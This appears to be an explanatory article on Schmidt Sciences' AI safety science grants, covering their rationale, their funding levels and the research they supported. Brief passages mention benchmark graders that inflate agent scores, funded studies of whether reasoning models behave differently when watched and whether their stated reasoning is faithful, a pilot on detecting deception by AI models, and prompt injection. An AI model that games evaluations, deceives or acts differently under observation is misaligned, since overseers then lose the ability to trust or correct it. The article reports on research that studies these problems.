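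Some of the flaws were basic. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing scores 38%, which beats an agent based on GPT-4o. The team also found a mistake in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader looked for signs of an attempt without checking whether it had worked, which inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

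The checklist doesn't depend on any particular model, so it should stay useful longer than a benchmark. It falls short of the agenda's goals, though, because it can show that a test measures what its designers intended but not that the result predicts how an agent will behave in use.

The second paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), comes from Narayanan's group at Princeton. It addresses the same subject as the "Five Nines" grant, though this doesn't prove that the grant paid for the work. The paper proposes twelve measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe an agent is, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

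One of these measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If p is its success rate on a task over repeated attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. Consider two agents that both have an accuracy of 50%. One always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 1. The other solves every task half of the time and scores 0. A user could learn what to trust the first agent with, but not the second.

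Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. They describe their reliability measures as independent of accuracy, but consistency can't be entirely independent, because an agent with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96 on it. Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is most useful for agents that still fail often.

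Their safety score can hide rare but severe harm. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that causes minor harm in 4%. Because of this, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score and also report frequency and severity separately.

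## Why a science funder took up AI safety, and how much it spent

Schmidt Sciences justified these grants by arguing that almost everyone would benefit from a science of AI safety but hardly anyone was paying for it. In its February 2025 launch announcement, it called the field "essential yet underfunded" and said university researchers lacked the resources to contribute. Belinsky blamed the shortage on philanthropists, commercial AI labs and governments. Schmidt Sciences did not explain in the announcement why these groups gave so little.

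Schmidt Sciences later wrote on its program page that the leading labs do most of the safety research on the largest models, but have less incentive to pay for basic research than for better products, especially when the benefits of that research are widely spread or take years to appear. The staff therefore describe advances in the field as "a global public good" that philanthropists should pay academics and nonprofits to produce.

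Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety science benefits many people who don't pay for it.
2. Companies therefore invest too little in it.
3. Governments and other philanthropies don't make up the difference.
4. Academics have the skill to do the work but lack computing power and access to models.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

A published method for testing LLMs is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. If a method cost $10 million to develop and saved each of five companies $3 million, the companies would save $15 million in total, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million.

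The argument is weaker for research that mainly helps one company. A developer whose model leaks private data will lose customers, so it has good reason to fix the problem. Companies can also share the cost of research that helps them all, as four did with the AI Safety Fund. Some individual companies also fund outside research. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" for work on keeping superhuman AI systems safe, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The announcement doesn't give Schmidt's share.

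So companies do pay for some research that their competitors can use. But Schmidt Sciences claims only that companies have weaker incentives to fund such research than to fund product work, and that seems right. Rohin Shah, who directs research on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start* (Heaven, 2026), saying that academics can look far ahead and do work that "isn't top of mind at industry labs". Shah wasn't neutral, since he was promoting a joint grant program with Schmidt Sciences at the time, but he was describing a limit of labs like his own.

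That joint program made the argument a criterion for choosing grants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem. A defense against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, might do badly by this standard because every company that sells agents needs one, while a general theory of such attacks might do better.

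### Governments and other philanthropies

The third premise is harder to assess. At about the time of the launch, Open Philanthropy was offering four times as much. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it set aside roughly $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications, and described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. At least for this funder, the supply of good proposals may have limited spending as much as the supply of money did.

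Governments also funded related work. The US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave $20 million in May 2023 to start TRAILS (2025), an institute for trustworthy AI. It focuses on public participation and human rights, so it overlaps little with technical research on testing. Open Philanthropy's call also listed three programs at the UK's AI Security Institute, including grants for "systemic" AI safety and a bounty for new evaluations.

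Schmidt Sciences never said how much money would be enough, so it's hard to say exactly how underfunded the field was. The first 27 grants, the AI Safety Fund, the OpenAI grants, the Open Philanthropy call and the TRAILS award add up to about $90 million over several years. This total is incomplete, but it is less than many companies spend on developing a single large model, which roughly supports the claim that the field was underfunded.

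Open Philanthropy's list of other funders includes a Schmidt Sciences request for proposals called SAFE-AI, which is also the title of the 2024 agenda. This is the best evidence that the first round of grants began with a call that people outside Schmidt Sciences knew about. Open Philanthropy might have meant the second round, which opened in March 2025, but that call had a different title.

### What $10 million could buy

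Academics are widely thought to lack resources, but it is unclear whether $10 million could do much about it. OpenAI's grants included a one-year fellowship for graduate students, with $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for computing and research. At that rate, the average Schmidt Sciences grant of about $370,000 would support one student for two and a half years. A small team could run many experiments on existing models with that amount, but it couldn't train anything close to a frontier model, since a large model can cost ten times the whole $10 million.

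Schmidt Sciences makes its grants go further by limiting overhead to 10% of a project's cost, so a university can keep no more than $50,000 of a $500,000 award for general expenses. It also added computing power and model access, but didn't publish how much each project could use.

OpenAI provided the model access, so some grantees depended on a company whose products they might criticize. One grantee, Kolter, also sits on its board. The announcements don't include the terms of access or describe how the staff handled possible conflicts of interest. There is no sign that either connection affected the research, and OpenAgentSafety reported results in which an OpenAI model did worst. Still, a program that funds independent testing is safer if it gets model access from several companies.

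The staff seem to have recognized this. In the spring of 2025, Schmidt Sciences wrote that it was developing partnerships with other model providers. A year later, it offered applicants credits from "frontier model providers", access to its own advanced chips, and help from software engineers. This should allow more academics to study existing models in depth.

### Eric Schmidt's reasons and interests

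Eric Schmidt gave his reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* article of 26 January 2024, which the Siebel School quotes in its notice about the program. He called LLMs "impressive human achievements" and said that developers refine them, up to millions of times, by checking how close they come to a "correct answer". He then wrote, "What's still difficult is to encode human values." In his statement for the launch a year later, he warned that AI systems might act against human values and interests, but called this risk "not inevitable".

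Schmidt's concern was how to make AI systems behave well, while the 2024 agenda was mostly about how to test them. The grants he had supported at OpenAI were closer to his concern. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the grants, dates their launch to 14 December 2023 and thanks Schmidt for his support. The grants covered ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The Schmidt Sciences program took up this subject in its 2026 agenda, and in that respect has moved toward its founder's earlier interests.

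In May 2023, Schmidt told NBC that he worried about "premature regulation" and would prefer an agreement among the leading companies to avoid "a race to the bottom", as Fortune (2023) reported. In response, Al-Sibai wrote on the technology site Futurism that Schmidt was "still thinking like a tech CEO". But in a different interview, reported by Quartz, Schmidt worried that a company in a race might skip safety tests, and said governments were "not yet" doing what they needed to do.

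In March 2025, a few weeks after the launch, Eric Schmidt published a paper with Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they warned against a reckless race to superintelligence and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. Both co-authors had links to the program. Hendrycks's organization supplied the program's computing power, and researchers at Wang's company wrote the GSM1k paper that the 2024 agenda cites.

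No published criticism appears to connect Schmidt's commercial or defense interests with this program. A critic could argue that Schmidt, as a former head of Google, has an interest in safety research that makes AI easier to sell or makes strict regulation look unnecessary. But better tests would be at least as useful to a regulator as to a company that wants to regulate itself.

The closest criticisms concern the Schmidts' other projects. When they launched AI2050 in 2022, the forum post *Eric Schmidt’s new AI2050 Fund* welcomed the money for safety researchers but expected the program to advance AI capabilities too, and was unsure whether the net effect would be good. In January 2026, when Schmidt Sciences announced a space telescope, the historian Jordan Bimm raised a more general objection in Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade’s End*,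 arguing that whoever pays for science also influences what people learn from it. Feldman said that Schmidt Sciences was not replacing public agencies but funding areas that they "really aren't designed for".

Feldman's reply doesn't fully answer Bimm, because a funder that fills gaps still decides which gaps matter. For example, the safety program's staff chose to leave out catastrophic risk in 2024. But Open Philanthropy was spending more on different questions, so Schmidt Sciences could not set the field's direction by itself.

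### The program among the Schmidts' other commitments

The first round was small by the Schmidts' standards:

| Commitment | Amount | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Science, first round | about $10 million | 27 research projects |
| AI2050 | $125 million | Fellowships over five years from 2022 |
| AI in Science fellowships | $148 million | Postdoctoral researchers who use AI in other sciences |
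| Lazuli Space Observatory | hundreds of millions | A space telescope with a three-meter mirror |

The fellowships for AI in science began under Schmidt Futures, with 160 researchers at nine universities and plans for a new group each year for six years. According to UC San Diego, they brought Schmidt Futures' support for people who develop and use AI to $400 million. Schmidt Sciences didn't publish a price for the telescope, but R&D World reported that Feldman told reporters it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

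The first safety round was worth 8% of AI2050's total and about 7% of the postdoctoral program's. Those totals are commitments over several years, so comparing single rounds is fairer. Schmidt Sciences awarded up to $12 million to the December 2024 fellows of AI2050, its main fellowship program for AI researchers. The safety program's round two months later was almost as large, at $10 million. AI2050's next round, in November 2025, was worth $18 million (Schmidt Sciences).

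AI2050 had also funded some safety research since 2022. Its founders drew up a list of hard problems that people would have to solve for AI to benefit society by 2050. One was the safety and control of increasingly powerful AI, including catastrophic risks and "provably beneficial systems". Others included robustness, security, and treaties to prevent a dangerous race. One of the earlier fellows, Jacob Steinhardt, founded Transluce, a startup that develops technology for understanding AI systems.

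This work continues with the 2026 group of 28 fellows. Francis Bach plans an external auditing system that would check whether the evidence supports an AI's action or the AI should defer. Sahar Abdelnabi will study what happens when AI agents trust each other too much, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

The new program had a narrower focus than AI2050, which supports individual researchers in subjects as varied as drug discovery and economics. The safety program funds projects, often by teams, that address a common set of technical questions, and it gives them shared computing and an annual meeting. Even on safety, its 2024 agenda was narrower, leaving out the catastrophic risks and international agreements that AI2050's list included.

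The other commitments suggest a further reason for funding AI safety. The Schmidts had already spent heavily on getting scientists to use AI, and scientists can't rely on tools that fail unpredictably. Nobody at Schmidt Sciences seems to have given this as the motive, but it fits the rest of the Schmidts' giving better than a concern about catastrophe alone.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

Schmidt Sciences offered larger awards after the first round and joined other funders in two calls:

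| Call | Opened or announced | Size of each award | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference-time computing | March 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Up to $1.3 million | Up to $20 million, all partners |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Early 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | Not stated |
| AI interpretability pilot | 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | Not stated |
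| Multi-agent safety | June 2026 | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million, all partners |

The call on inference-time computing, which was about reasoning models, led to 20 projects. Several examine whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and another examines whether reasoning models behave differently when someone is watching. Each project was limited to $500,000, so the 20 cost at most $10 million. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports $300,000 for Aylin Caliskan's work on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward a conclusion one already favors. This seems to be the only award with a published amount.

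The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, whose other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it would join but did not say what it would contribute. Two of Schmidt Sciences' first-round grantees, Kolter and Yoshua Bengio, sit on the project's advisory board. They are obvious choices, but the overlap also shows how few people guide funding in this field.

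The main call of 2026 was the biggest change. The staff were most interested in the higher tier, for ambitious projects lasting up to three years. One award of $5 million would equal half of the first round. The staff also warned that a proposal for a new benchmark would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark measures what it should, a standard that some of the first 27 projects might not have met. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a separate pilot on detecting and reducing deception by AI models.

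Schmidt Sciences manages the multi-agent call for a group that includes Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the call on the grounds that most safety evaluations examine one model at a time, but millions of agents from different organizations may soon interact. Shah said there wasn't yet a field of research on the subject. Heaven points out that Google DeepMind's own research budgets are far larger than the $10 million on offer.

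Schmidt Sciences' spending under the 2026 calls can't yet be totaled because neither set of awards appears to be public. The staff planned to announce decisions on the main call that summer and on the multi-agent call in the autumn. The program page features only the projects from the two 2025 rounds, which together cost roughly $20 million at most. Future award totals may also overstate spending. A team that wins $5 million over three years may not receive all of it, because Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time and makes later payments depend on progress.
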